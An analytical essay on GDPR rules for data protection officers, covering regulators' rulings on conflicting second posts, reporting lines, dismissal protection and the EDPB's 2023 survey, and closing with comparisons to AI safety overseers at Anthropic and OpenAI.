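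The difficulty of checking one's own decisions affects only part of a DPO's work. The DPO at Proximus could still have reviewed marketing or billing independently, and the misdirected bills that prompted the inquiry did not come from the DPO's three departments. A company might reasonably ask to keep its DPO and have somebody else review those departments. The CNPD's investigator was open to that solution, while the Belgian authority did not discuss it in either case. However, audit and investigation departments may hold files that could get employees dismissed, so a gap in supervision there could matter a good deal even if they process little of the company's data.

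Proximus also had a problem that the authority did not mention. Its DPO headed internal audit as well as compliance and risk management, two second-line functions that internal audit is meant to check. The director could not have audited those functions independently even if someone else had been DPO.

### Does heading any department suffice?

The chamber wrote in the Proximus decision that the role of department head is incompatible with that of DPO. The privacy site datenschutz notizen called the authority's interpretation very strict. The law firm CMS observed that the DPO had held none of the senior posts that the Working Party named, and Global Compliance News noted that the interpretation could apply to the head of any department.

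The authority's decision can be criticised mainly for turning a case-by-case test into something close to a ban. The authority had quoted the guidelines' instruction to look at each organisation's structure, an approach the Court of Justice later confirmed in X-FAB, but its reasoning would give the same answer for almost any structure. Going beyond the Working Party's list was not in itself a mistake, because the list only gave examples of a more general rule.

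In the bank decision, the chamber added a qualification, referring to the head of a department "within which personal data are also processed". Very few department heads fall outside that description, because anyone who manages a team probably keeps some record of their staff's holidays and performance, and those records are personal data. If they were enough to create a conflict, managing even three translators would disqualify someone from being a DPO.

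A DPO with their own staff seems to have the same problem, since a privacy office keeps files on the people who complain to it. One answer is that running the privacy office is part of the DPO's role, not one of the "other tasks" that Article 38(6) restricts. That answer works for the DPO but not for the manager of the translators.

The German judges' test deals better with both, because it requires a conflict serious enough to call the DPO's independence into question. A bank's investigation files or an insurer's checks on its clients could create such a conflict, but three translators' holiday records hardly would. The DPOs at the bank and the insurer would probably still fail this test. The DPO at Proximus probably would too, although the authority recorded much less about what data the departments held.

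Companies in Belgium would be unwise to rely on this milder reading. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2022) concluded after both Belgian decisions that even purely advisory leadership posts were "probably not" compatible with the DPO role.

### A compliance officer who heads nothing

The Luxembourg case suggests that an ordinary compliance officer can become DPO. The CNPD knew that the insurer's new DPO had been a senior compliance specialist and didn't object, though its decision doesn't record whether the new DPO kept any compliance work. Ronco, Gerlach and colleagues similarly thought, based on the Proximus case, that a DPO could belong to a compliance, audit, risk or legal department as long as the DPO had no operational responsibility there (*The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO*, Cleary Gottlieb, 2020).

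Whether the two roles conflict depends on the work the officer does, as the Working Party's warning about junior roles implies. A compliance officer who explains the money laundering rules to colleagues should be able to serve as DPO, but one who decides which customers' payments the bank's software will examine, and what data it will use, may have a conflict of interest.

It is harder to say whether a DPO can also be a money laundering reporting officer who heads no department. The reporting officer may have to decide whether to report a client to the authorities, and the DPO may later have to consider whether the organisation handled that client's data lawfully. The Belgian authority's 2019 warning over a DPO who decided an erasure request suggests that individual decisions like this can also create a conflict. The CNPD did not have to settle the point, because the insurer's DPO was both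 reporting officer and head of compliance, and the investigator relied on the head of compliance role.

The concern about secrecy could also exclude people who don't head a department. A junior investigator in a bank's special investigation unit who has no say in how the unit uses data would pass a test that looked only at who decides the purposes and means of processing. But an employee who thinks the bank is monitoring them unlawfully might hesitate to tell a DPO who could be investigating them the following month. A DPO who stepped down as head of the unit would still have this problem until they also stopped investigating.

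A DPO who stays in the compliance department no longer reviews their own decisions, but may have to criticise the head of compliance, who may be their boss. That gives them a reason to be lenient. The GDPR addresses this pressure through separate rules on instructions, reporting and dismissal.

### Who is left to appoint?

The practical objection to the Belgian reading is that it leaves companies with few internal candidates. Many had considered giving the role to an existing employee, according to Morrison Foerster's *One Hat Too Many for the European Data Protection Officer*. The Working Party's list had already cast doubt on whether many senior managers could serve, and the Belgian authority then ruled out those who often know the most about regulation and have the standing to be heard. The DPO Centre, which supplies DPOs to other companies and so stands to gain from outsourcing, warned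 that smaller companies might struggle to comply without it.

The objection that candidates are scarce is weak for large organisations. The bank appointed a full-time DPO, and the insurer found a new one among its own deputies. A company with Proximus's turnover can afford a full-time DPO. A shortage of candidates also doesn't make a head of audit more independent of the audit department. At most, it is a reason for regulators to allow more time or accept a substitute reviewer.

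The objection is stronger for a small company that must have a DPO because its core business is, say, tracking people's locations on a large scale. If it has a dozen employees, anyone experienced enough to be DPO may already help decide how the product uses data. Article 38(6) has no exception for small companies, and none of the three cases involved a small company.

Large companies face a different problem. A deputy or specialist who replaces a director as DPO may have less influence. Senior managers might ignore advice from a compliance specialist that they would have taken from the director of audit, risk and compliance. The GDPR requires every DPO, however junior, to report directly to the highest level of management, which is meant to make up for this lack of influence.

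## DPOs who also held IT, legal or executive posts

A company that wants people to listen to its DPO could appoint someone who already has influence, such as its managing director or head of IT. They know the systems and can often get a fault fixed the same day. But they also chose or run much of what a DPO has to check, so they come closer to overseeing their own system than Proximus's director of audit, risk and compliance did.

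### An IT manager in Bavaria

Germany required many companies to have a DPO long before the GDPR. Under the old Federal Data Protection Act, a company needed one if at least ten people worked on the automated processing of personal data. It could appoint an employee or hire someone from outside. The DPO had to be reliable and independent. According to Global Compliance News (2016), this excluded anyone whose other duties conflicted with monitoring.

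A Bavarian company appointed its IT manager as DPO. BayLDA, the state's data protection regulator for private companies, fined the company and explained why in a press release, *Datenschutzbeauftragter darf keinen Interessenkonflikten unterliegen* (2016). An IT manager is one of the main people whose work a DPO has to check, so this DPO would have been checking their own work. The regulator concluded that nobody with significant operational responsibility for data processing can independently check data protection.

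That reasoning applies even if the IT manager doesn't decide why the company uses data. The sales department usually decides that it wants a customer list, and the personnel department that it wants staff files. The IT manager decides where to store them, who can open them and when the system deletes them. In the GDPR's terms, these are mostly decisions about means. The Article 29 Working Party evidently thought such decisions were enough for a conflict, since it put the head of IT on its list of doubtful posts. This seems right, because a company can have a good reason to hold medical records and still harm patients by storing them badly.

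BayLDA wrote that such a position is incompatible with the DPO role "as a rule" (*in aller Regel*), so there may be exceptions. For example, an IT manager at a small subsidiary might only look after laptops while the parent company runs every system that holds personal data. A technician who installs what others have chosen also lacks the responsibility that worried the regulator.

The regulator fined the company only after telling it about the conflict and asking it to appoint someone else. The company repeatedly promised to do so as part of a reorganisation, but for months it sent no proof of a suitable appointment. A shortage of suitable employees would have been a poor excuse, since the company could have hired an outside DPO. The fine became final, though the regulator didn't publish the amount.

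### A managing director in Berlin

In the Berlin regulator's best-known case on this subject, the DPO of an e-commerce group's subsidiary was also managing director of two service companies in the same group. Those companies handled the subsidiary's customer data as processors, answering customers' questions and carrying out orders on its behalf. BlnBDI's *Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2022) announced a fine of €525,000 against the subsidiary.

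Suppose a customer complains that a call-centre worker gave their address to a stranger. The DPO has to find out whether the service company trained its staff properly and checked callers' identities. At this group, the DPO was also responsible for that training and for the cost of better checks. An independent DPO might even advise the subsidiary to stop using the service company if it performed badly enough, but this DPO was the service company's managing director and would be unlikely to want to lose the work.

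The ban on determining purposes and means doesn't fully describe the conflict in this case. A processor is supposed to follow the controller's instructions, so in law the subsidiary decided why and how to use its customers' data. The law firm Bird & Bird summarised the regulator's view as that the DPO had helped to define the processing he monitored. But BlnBDI's main argument was that he had to monitor companies he ran. He would have had that problem even if the subsidiary had dictated every detail, because a managing director is still responsible for whether staff follow the instructions. The following year, the Court of Justice adopted a wider test, whether a second job "could impair" the DPO's work, which describes this conflict better.

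The regulator had issued a warning in 2021. When it checked again in 2022, the same person was still DPO. In setting the fine, it considered the group's turnover, which was in the hundreds of millions of euros, and the DPO's importance as a contact for large numbers of employees and customers. It also faulted the company for deliberately keeping the DPO in place for almost a year after the warning. It reduced the fine because the company had cooperated extensively and ended the conflict during the proceedings.

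The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it. The company objected, and the Berlin Regional Court gave judgment on 8 July 2024. According to BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2024*, the court considered the breach minor because the service companies handled only ordinary contact details such as names, addresses and telephone numbers. It therefore gave the group's turnover little weight and required only a fine high enough to make breaking the rule more expensive than following it. But the court treated the fact that the company had ignored the warning as a reason to increase the fine.

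The regulator's account leaves out the resulting amount and whether the judgment became final. Lawyers still quote €525,000, but the court's reasoning suggests the company may have paid less.

It makes sense to judge a conflict partly by the data involved, because an unsupervised clinic can do more damage than an unsupervised call centre with a list of addresses. On that view, companies that handle medical data should pay more for the same mistake, but several have so far paid much less.

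### Company heads and board members

The chairman of the board of Specer, a Polish medical company, was also its DPO for almost six years. The Polish regulator, UODO, found out in 2023, when the company reported that it had given a patient someone else's documents and the report named the chairman as DPO. UODO fined the company PLN 11,365, or about €2,700 (*The chairman of a company may not be a DPO*, UODO, 2025).

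Specer made the unusual argument that its chairman could also be DPO because the two roles were "complementary". A medical company must keep its patients' secrets, it said, and its chairman was in charge of doing so. Specer accepted that a DPO must be independent enough to report risks, and that in other industries a chairman's interests might differ from those of the people whose data the company holds.

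Specer's argument is better than it may look. A chairman who cares about confidentiality can order new locks or retrain the receptionists without persuading anyone. Many conflicts of interest exist because a manager wants something the DPO might forbid, and Specer denied that its chairman wanted any such thing.

But two people can share a goal and still disagree about whether one of them has made a mistake. If the patient received the wrong documents because the chairman had left the reception desk short of staff, Specer needed somebody to tell the chairman so. UODO replied that a company can look after data properly only if an independent DPO can point out problems to its managers, even when fixing them is difficult and seems expensive. The chairman also has to pay the staff and the rent, which may well compete with protecting patients' privacy.

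Regulators in Austria and Estonia reached the same result. An Austrian company with about 200 employees, which ran a diagnostic laboratory during the Covid-19 pandemic, made its managing director its DPO in 2021. It was fined €5,000, according to *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms. In Estonia, the genetic testing company Asper Biogene had appointed a member of its management board as DPO. After a breach in 2023 exposed sensitive data, the regulator fined the company €85,000, of which €5,000 was for the DPO's conflict of interests, according to an overview on Mondaq.

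When a DPO is also a managing director, a regulator hardly needs to work out which decisions the DPO took, because a company's management is responsible for all its data processing, including processing it has delegated. The title of managing director is therefore stronger evidence of a conflict than the title of department head, which the Belgian authority relied on in the Proximus case.

The evidence matters more when the DPO's other post is below board level. In January 2026 the Polish regulator, UODO, fined the postal operator Poczta Polska, whose DPO also held a managerial post directly connected with the processing of personal data. UODO's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, wrote in its *Podsumowanie miesiąca* that a DPO may have other functions, but that the organisation must first analyse the risk in writing, and must also set working rules that exclude a conflict and leave the DPO enough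 time. ODO 24's *Summary of GDPR financial penalties* lists what appears to be the same fine, dated 2 January 2026, at PLN 978,128 (about €230,000).

Wróblewski's advice would help an organisation that is still deciding whom to appoint, because writing down what the second job involves may reveal that it includes choosing customer databases. But if a manager still chooses the databases, the jobs remain incompatible even if the organisation writes that the manager will be impartial. The rules have to give that decision to somebody else.

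The size of a fine is a poor guide to how serious the conflict was. A chairman who is also DPO has a more obvious conflict than a postal service manager who is, but Specer paid about one-eightieth of Poczta Polska's apparent fine. Regulators take turnover into account, and in Bavaria and Berlin they also punished companies for ignoring instructions to change their DPO. Both German companies might have avoided a fine by complying when first told.

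### Security posts

Security staff seem to be natural candidates for DPO, because data protection law includes keeping personal data safe. A Polish case against Toyota Bank Polska does not rule them out, because the regulator fined the bank for something other than combining the two roles.

Toyota Bank's DPO also worked as an IT auditor and security specialist, first in the bank's security team and later in its security department. The DPO reported to the department's director, who also managed data processing operations. UODO's *Fine for Toyota Bank for improperly located DPO* (2025) records the bank's defence that the DPO was completely independent and that the reporting line covered only administrative matters, such as approving leave and setting pay.

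The regulator rejected this and, in December 2024, fined the bank PLN 261,918 (€60,000) for the DPO's position and PLN 314,302 (€72,000) for leaving its credit scoring of customers out of its processing records and its impact assessment. The DPO's position therefore accounts for less than half of the €132,000 total. UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the appeal brought by Toyota Bank Polska* (2025) reports that an administrative court dismissed the bank's appeal on 18 September 2025.

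According to the summary in EDPB's *Polish SA*, the DPO fine was for a breach of Article 38(3), which requires a DPO to report directly to top management and forbids giving the DPO instructions. It was not for a conflict of interests under Article 38(6). A regulator can raise both problems in one case, as Norway's did against the telecoms company Telenor in 2025, but the Polish regulator objected to the DPO's reporting line. The bank would have avoided the main breach that the regulator found if the same person had done both jobs but reported to the management board.

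It might still have broken Article 38(6), depending on what the security work involved. An IT auditor who tests whether former employees can still log in is checking other people's work, much as a DPO does. A security specialist who chooses software to scan employees' emails and decides how long to keep the results is making decisions that a DPO would have to review.

In 2021 the Belgian authority took a similar position on chief information security officers (CISOs), who lead an organisation's defence against data theft and other attacks. According to Mondaq, it accepted that a CISO could also be DPO if the CISO post was advisory and could not influence the purposes and means of processing. This is surprisingly mild, because the authority had treated the heads of advisory departments as deciding how those departments used data, and a CISO may well have a team, which will have records of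 who logged in and when. The authority would probably say that it judges each organisation on its own facts, as it told the bank it fined later that year.

Most chief information security officers (CISOs) do more than advise, since they choose security tools or set access rules. The German judges in the X-FAB case treated deciding who has access as part of deciding the means of processing. The website GDPR Summary says the CISO post is likely to conflict with the DPO role, because a security strategy involves setting priorities.

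Security and privacy can also conflict. A CISO who suspects an employee of stealing files may want to record everything staff do on their computers and keep the records for years. Both the CISO and the DPO want to protect customers' data, but employees have privacy rights too, so the DPO has to ask whether less monitoring would be enough. Someone with both jobs would have to question their own monitoring plans on the employees' behalf.

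### Legal posts

The Working Party warned about lawyers who represent an organisation in court, but the fines in Germany, Belgium, Austria, Estonia and Poland all concerned other posts. Whether a lawyer can also serve as DPO depends partly on which legal work they would do.

Advising on the law is already one of a DPO's tasks. If the marketing department asks whether it may use customers' purchase histories to choose which adverts to show them, an in-house lawyer or a DPO could answer. The DPO may later have to check whether that advice was right, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht accepted this as a normal part of the job.

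A lawyer's advice still differs from a DPO's. Managers may ask a lawyer for the most convenient reading of the law that a court might accept. A DPO must also consider the risk to customers, and may advise against a plan that the company could probably defend. A lawyer who negotiates what customer data a supplier will receive and how long it may keep the data is doing more than advising, because those terms help determine how the company processes data.

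*Defending the organisation in a dispute* is the clearest problem. The Working Party wrote about external DPOs in data protection court cases, but an employee would face the same difficulty. The employee might have to argue against a customer who had earlier complained to them, as DPO, in confidence.

Article 39 also requires the DPO to cooperate with the data protection authority, whereas a lawyer defending the company in a dispute with the authority may advise saying as little as possible. A DPO can pass on the authority's questions and help it obtain documents, but somebody else should write the company's defence. The Working Party's warning doesn't cover a lawyer who only defends the company over a late delivery or an unpaid tax bill, though such work could still leave a DPO short of time.

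*Heading the legal department* combines several of these problems. The head may never appear in court, but usually supervises the lawyers who do and helps decide whether to fight or settle. The department also decides what evidence to collect about opponents and how long to keep it. That alone would make its head fail the Belgian authority's test. The head would probably also fail the stricter German test for a serious conflict if the department handled many disputes over personal data. GDPR Summary considers a chief legal counsel an unlikely candidate because the role influences which risks the company accepts and how it uses data.

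A law firm that acts as a company's outside DPO could have a conflict of interest even if it never represents the company in court. If it also sells the company a lot of other legal work, it has a financial reason not to upset its client. Article 38(6) could cover this as a conflict between two tasks, although regulators have given little guidance on how much other work is too much.

### Can the DPO also be the AI officer?

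Some organisations now appoint an "AI officer" to take charge of how they use AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't create such a post, so each organisation decides what the officer does. The DPO is an obvious choice for the role, since many AI systems use personal data and the DPO already knows how to assess risks.

No data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether a DPO may also be an AI officer, but DPOs' associations have discussed it more. *Is the DPO the right person to be the AI Officer* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question for the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations. *AI Officer and DPO*, from the European Federation of Data Protection Officers, points out that people use the title "AI officer" for two incompatible jobs. The first is to encourage the organisation to adopt AI quickly and get as much as possible out of it, and the second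 is to set rules, watch for risks and make sure the organisation complies with the law. The federation sees a conflict of interests in giving one person both jobs, and compares only the second job to a DPO's.

These associations represent DPOs and have an interest in how organisations define the role, so their views carry less weight than a regulator's. The distinction is still useful but needs refining, because an AI officer concerned only with risk can also make decisions that a DPO must review.

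A DPO with enough time could also serve as an AI officer whose role is only to coordinate. Such an officer keeps a list of the organisation's AI systems, arranges staff training, reminds departments when a review is due and collects their reports for the board. None of these tasks determines why or how the organisation processes personal data, and they resemble work that the Working Party already accepted for DPOs, such as keeping the register of processing operations.

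An AI officer who selects and deploys systems, by contrast, would have a conflict of interest as DPO. Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. The AI officer chooses the supplier, decides that the software will read applicants' CVs and past test results, and switches it on for every vacancy. These are decisions about the purposes and means of processing personal data. As DPO, the same person would have to advise on the impact assessment and then check whether the software treated applicants lawfully. The conflict is at least as clear as the Bavarian IT manager's, and it would remain even if the officer reported to the board or had written an excellent policy on impartiality.

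Many AI officers will have duties that are harder to classify as either overseeing systems or running them. For example, a coordinator may have to decide which proposed systems need a full review. If a department can then launch a "low-risk" system without further checks, the coordinator has in effect approved it. As with erasure requests, the DPO could recommend a category and leave the decision to a manager.

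A DPO can attend an AI committee's meetings, explain the risks and record an objection, but voting on whether to buy a system would make the DPO one of the people who decided. The Bundesarbeitsgericht left open whether one vote among several is enough for a conflict in the case of ordinary works council members. An organisation can avoid the same question by giving the DPO a seat without a vote.

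Performance targets can also create a conflict of interest. An AI officer whose bonus depends on how many employees use a chatbot has a reason to approve new uses, even if the IT department chose and runs the chatbot. A DPO shouldn't accept such a target, even when the job description calls the work "coordination".

The conflict would be weaker if the AI officer handled only systems that use no personal data, such as software that predicts when a factory's pumps will fail, because the DPO would then have little to review. But few organisations could keep an AI officer's work that narrow for long. Even the pump software might hold personal data, such as a record of which engineer ignored an alarm.

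### Posts, decisions and outcomes

The table brings together the main rulings and guidance on second posts, including those from Belgium, Luxembourg and the X-FAB case.

| DPO's second post | Who decided | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT manager | BayLDA, 2016 | Operational responsibility for data processing | Final fine of unpublished amount, under pre-GDPR law |
| Managing director of two service companies | BlnBDI, 2022; Berlin Regional Court, 2024 | Monitored companies that he ran | €525,000 fine; the court reassessed the amount |
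| Managing director of a laboratory | Austrian authority | No assurance against a conflict | €5,000 fine |
| Management board member, Asper Biogene | Estonian authority | Conflict with the board role | €5,000 of an €85,000 fine |
| Chairman, Specer | UODO, 2025 | No independence from management | PLN 11,365 fine |
| Manager, Poczta Polska | UODO, 2026 | Managerial post directly tied to data processing | Fine, apparently PLN 978,128 |
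| IT auditor and security specialist, Toyota Bank | UODO, 2024; administrative court, 2025 | Reported to the security director instead of the board; no finding under Article 38(6) | PLN 261,918 fine; the court dismissed the appeal |
| CISO with an advisory role | Belgian authority, 2021 | No influence on purposes and means | Compatible with the DPO role |
| Director of audit, risk and compliance, Proximus | Belgian authority, 2020 | Headed departments that the DPO had to check | €50,000 fine |
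| Head of three risk and investigation services at a bank | Belgian authority, 2021 | Decided how those services used personal data | €75,000 fine |
| Head of compliance at an insurer | CNPD, 2021 | Helped to set up checks on clients | Reprimand |
| Works council chair, X-FAB | Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023 | Represented a council that decided how to use staff data | The court upheld his removal as DPO, under pre-GDPR law |
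| Lawyer defending the organisation in data protection cases | Article 29 Working Party guidelines | Must argue the organisation's side | Warning of a possible conflict; no fine |

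## Instructions, reporting lines and dismissal

A DPO with no second job can still lack independence. The chief executive might tell them what conclusion to reach, a manager might soften their report before the board sees it, or the company might sack them for writing it. Taking away a second post, as the Belgian authority made Proximus do, would solve none of these problems, which the GDPR deals with separately in Article 38(2) and (3).

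### What an organisation owes its DPO

Article 38(2) requires the organisation to give the DPO the resources they need, including access to personal data and to the operations that use it, and to help them keep their knowledge up to date. Under Article 38(3), the organisation must ensure that nobody instructs the DPO on how to carry out DPO tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. Article 38(3) also requires the DPO to report directly to the highest level of management.

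Managers may reject the DPO's advice, but the ban on instructions stops them from dictating it. The Article 29 Working Party gives the examples that a manager must not tell a DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the regulator. Managers also may not ask the DPO to rewrite unwelcome advice before they reject it.

The Working Party also read "penalise" broadly. A delayed promotion, a withheld benefit or a threat that nobody carries out can count as a penalty.

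Direct reporting matters most when the DPO and a manager disagree, because the manager may not want the board to hear about it. The Working Party wanted DPOs to be able to give their dissenting opinion to top management and to the people making the decision.

These guarantees depend on one another. A DPO who can't be dismissed may still miss a serious fault if they have only two hours a week to look for it, while one with plenty of staff may find the fault but keep quiet to protect their job.

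### Dismissal in Leistritz and X-FAB

The Court of Justice explained the ban on dismissal in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), eight months before its X-FAB judgment. LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, in January 2018 and its DPO two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work.

German law protects DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does. If the law obliges a company to have a DPO, the company can end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning facts serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This protection continues for a year after the person stops being DPO. Two German courts held that a restructuring was not just cause. The Bundesarbeitsgericht then asked the Court of Justice whether Germany could go further than the GDPR. A minority of German legal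 writers thought it could not, partly because the protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep a DPO for a long time.

The CJEU held that Article 38(3) protects DPOs, whether employees or outside contractors, from any decision that ends their duties, puts them at a disadvantage or penalises them, if the decision relates to their DPO tasks. The protection is meant to preserve their functional independence and does not regulate the rest of the employment relationship. A company that really was closing a department could therefore dismiss its DPO without breaching the GDPR, although it might breach German law. Member states may give DPOs more protection as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. The Court said a national law would go too far if it stopped a company from dismissing a DPO who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not do the job as the GDPR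 requires.

In X-FAB, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same limit to conflicts of interests. The GDPR's aims require a DPO who can act independently, so national law may not keep someone in the post if a conflict prevents them from doing so (paragraph 34). Job protection exists so that the DPO can be independent, so a DPO who has already lost that independence through a second job cannot use the protection to stay in the post.

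This limit could be abused, because the organisation usually decides what else its DPO does. A company that wanted to get rid of a troublesome DPO could put them in charge of a customer database and then remove them because of the conflict. The court didn't say which of the two jobs has to end. The fairest answer is for the company to take back the task it added, since Article 38(6) makes it responsible for preventing the conflict. That wouldn't have worked at X-FAB, where employees had elected FC to the works council and the employer could not remove him from it. FC also lost much less than LH stood to lose, because X-FAB removed him as DPO but did not end his employment.

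LH's second job as head of legal affairs might also have created a conflict of interest, but Leistritz relied on the restructuring to justify the dismissal, and nobody asked the Court about a possible conflict.

Most disputes about dismissal are likely to be about the employer's real reason, because few employers would write that they had sacked a DPO for giving unwelcome advice. In a Belgian case that Chambers and Partners describes, the employer blamed professional shortcomings that it said had nothing to do with the DPO's duties. The Brussels Labour Court held that the employer had to prove this. That matters because the employer holds the emails and appraisals that would show why it acted. However, this is one national court's approach, and Article 38(3) doesn't specify who has to prove what.

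### Telenor's part-time DPO

On 10 March 2025, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the telecoms company Telenor ASA NOK 4 million. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The authority began its inspection in 2021 after anonymous tips, according to GRC Report's *Telenor ASA Faces Sanctions for Deficiencies in Data Protection Officer Scheme*.

According to Jarbekk, an Oslo lawyer who quotes the decision at length, Telenor's DPO was employed half-time as DPO and half-time as an associate lawyer in the legal department. Telenor said the DPO role had taken up most of the person's working hours since October 2020, but it had never formalised this arrangement. The job description was a spreadsheet that listed the legal duties first, including support for contract negotiations, and then the DPO duties. The authority did not think the blank line between the two lists was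 enough to keep the roles separate.

The authority doubted whether an associate lawyer could be DPO, because such a lawyer depends on a supervising lawyer's support to obtain a full licence and so has a reason not to displease that person. It left the question open, and objected mainly that Telenor had never examined it. Partene (2025), in *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All*, notes that the company did not formally assess conflicts before adding the DPO's other duties, and had no document excluding the DPO from decisions on how it used personal data.

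The authority also criticised Telenor for not having assessed the DPO's shares in the company. It pointed out that a DPO's advice can change a company's business model and so affect its share price. Telenor replied that the DPO owned very few shares. Here too, the authority reached no conclusion on whether the holding was acceptable. It treated shares as relevant to independence even though they fall outside the wording of Article 38(6).

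The missing reporting line was a clearer failure. The job description mentioned reporting to senior management, but Telenor had no regular meeting for this and no agreed way to bring a problem to the board or chief executive. To report directly, a DPO would have had to bypass their managers on their own initiative. In the authority's view, that gave the DPO no practical opportunity to report. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*, the direct line was absent for about a year.

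The DPO also lacked time and money. The authority considered half a post too little for a company of about 1,500 employees. The DPO had no budget, so the line manager decided on each expense. To have an outside expert examine one of the legal department's projects, the DPO might have had to ask the head of that department to pay.

The best evidence that the second job did not cause all these problems is a report by an outside DPO who replaced the associate lawyer and held the role for a time. Jarbekk mentions no other post at Telenor for this DPO, who still described being "unable to perform the role effectively and independently" and blamed unclear reporting lines, poor access to top management and interference in reporting.

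The legal basis of the fine also suggests that the case is a better precedent on resources and reporting than on second jobs. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Telenor ASA* lists Article 38(2) and (3) among the provisions the authority cited, but not Article 38(6). Partene writes that the authority closely followed the reasoning in X-FAB, and it did ask similar questions about the DPO's influence on decisions, but it did not decide that the two posts were incompatible.

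Telenor argued that it had appointed a DPO voluntarily. The authority replied that the rules apply in full to a voluntary DPO, as the Working Party had said. It ordered Telenor to determine whether it needed a DPO, correct its records of processing and set up proper safeguards for the role. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that the company had by then ended its DPO arrangement, after receiving notice of the case.

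If an organisation can choose whether to have an overseer, strict conditions may lead it to have none, or to call the person something else. Jarbekk advises companies that do not need a DPO, and don't want to follow the rules, to use a different title. A company that does this at least has to give up the credit for having a DPO.

The fine was small for a company of Telenor's size. According to GRC Report, the authority took into account how long the case had lasted and the fact that it had found no specific harm to anyone's privacy.

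### The 2023 survey of DPOs

The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) gives the widest view of how common these problems are, which individual cases can't show. Twenty-five authorities took part, and most used a common questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs.

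Organisations wrote most of the replies behind these figures and had a reason to present themselves well. Some authorities sent questionnaires to tens of thousands of recipients, while others formally investigated a handful, so the number of replies per authority ranged from 10 to 10,257. The EDPB mostly reports the median or average of the national percentages, which gives each country equal weight regardless of its number of replies. The percentages below are therefore not shares of all 17,490 replies.

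A median of 17% of respondents said their DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data. 32.88% had their DPO draft and carry out impact assessments, which are the controller's task. In seven member states, more than 20% placed the DPO in the highest level of management. Up to 15 authorities thought some DPOs probably had a conflict of interest or that their independence was at risk.

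The sharpest difference in resources was between public and private bodies. In the four countries where authorities surveyed only private organisations, an average of 91% considered the DPO's resources sufficient. In the six surveys limited to public bodies, the average was 66%. DPOs in public bodies were also much less likely to have a deputy (36.4% against 56.3%) or a budget (26.6% against 56.8%). A median of 45.82% of DPOs worked full time. Part-time work is lawful and may be enough for a small organisation, but the questionnaire didn't cover the size of the organisations.

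The most common answer on reporting was that the DPO reported to top management once or twice a year (a median of 45.64%). In four member states, at least 30% said they did not expect the DPO to report to top management at all. Three authorities found DPOs who reported to lower managers instead. In one country, some organisation charts linked the DPO to top management only by a dotted line, so it was unclear whether the DPO could go to top management when necessary.

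A median of 13.82% of respondents said that their DPO received instructions on how to do the job, and in eight member states the figure was above 20%. Some of these respondents may have meant harmless requests, such as to review a contract by a certain date. But the true figure could be higher, because a company that knew the rule would be unlikely to admit to breaking it.

Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. The EDPB was cautious about this result, partly because employers gave most of the answers. It added that conflicts of interests may have kept the figures low. A DPO who helped to design a project is less likely to criticise it, and managers have no reason to punish a DPO who agrees with them.

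DPOs gave a less favourable picture than organisations did. On average, 60.7% of organisations said that they followed the DPO's opinions "very well", against 47.3% of DPOs. Similarly, 54.7% of organisations said that the DPO always had enough access to information, against 39.5% of DPOs. The two groups mostly came from different countries, so part of the gap may reflect national differences, but one would also expect this gap if organisations overrated their own conduct.

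The EDPB still called the overall results encouraging, because most respondents said that DPOs had clear tasks, received no instructions and had the means to do their work. But respondents reported instructions to DPOs almost as often as they reported DPOs taking part in decisions. A regulator that looked only for incompatible second jobs could therefore miss many DPOs who lack independence for other reasons.

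### Reports about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

No law gives AI safety overseers as such the guarantees in Article 38, but some AI companies have made promises that resemble parts of it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of implementing the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches to the RSO anonymously and to have a policy protecting people who report from retaliation. Reports about the RSO's own conduct would go to one or more board members. The RSO would regularly tell the board about substantial breaches and overall trends.

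The route to the board works well for a report that the RSO hid a test result, but many reports would be harder to classify. An engineer might report that the company released a model after a test that was too easy. This looks like a complaint about the testing team, but if the RSO had accepted the test as adequate, it is also a complaint about the RSO. An engineer who didn't know that would send the report to the RSO. Because the RSO is responsible for carrying out the framework, many reports of non-compliance will involve the RSO's work in this way, even without counting those that involve the RSO's other duties at the company.

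Sending every report to a board member as well as to the RSO would remove the need to guess. Directors might then receive a lot of trivial reports, but a member of their staff could sort them.

The protection from retaliation also differs from a DPO's, because it covers the employee who makes a report, while Article 38(3) covers the overseer who receives the report and has to act on it. An RSO who confirmed that a release had broken the rules might need protection more than the engineer who reported it, because the RSO cannot act anonymously. A promise not to punish reporters does not by itself stop a chief executive from telling the RSO what to conclude or replacing the RSO.

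### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

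The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

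Neither account of the dispute depends on anyone holding a second job. Banning safety researchers from also building or selling models would therefore have made no difference, but a rule like Article 38(3) might have.

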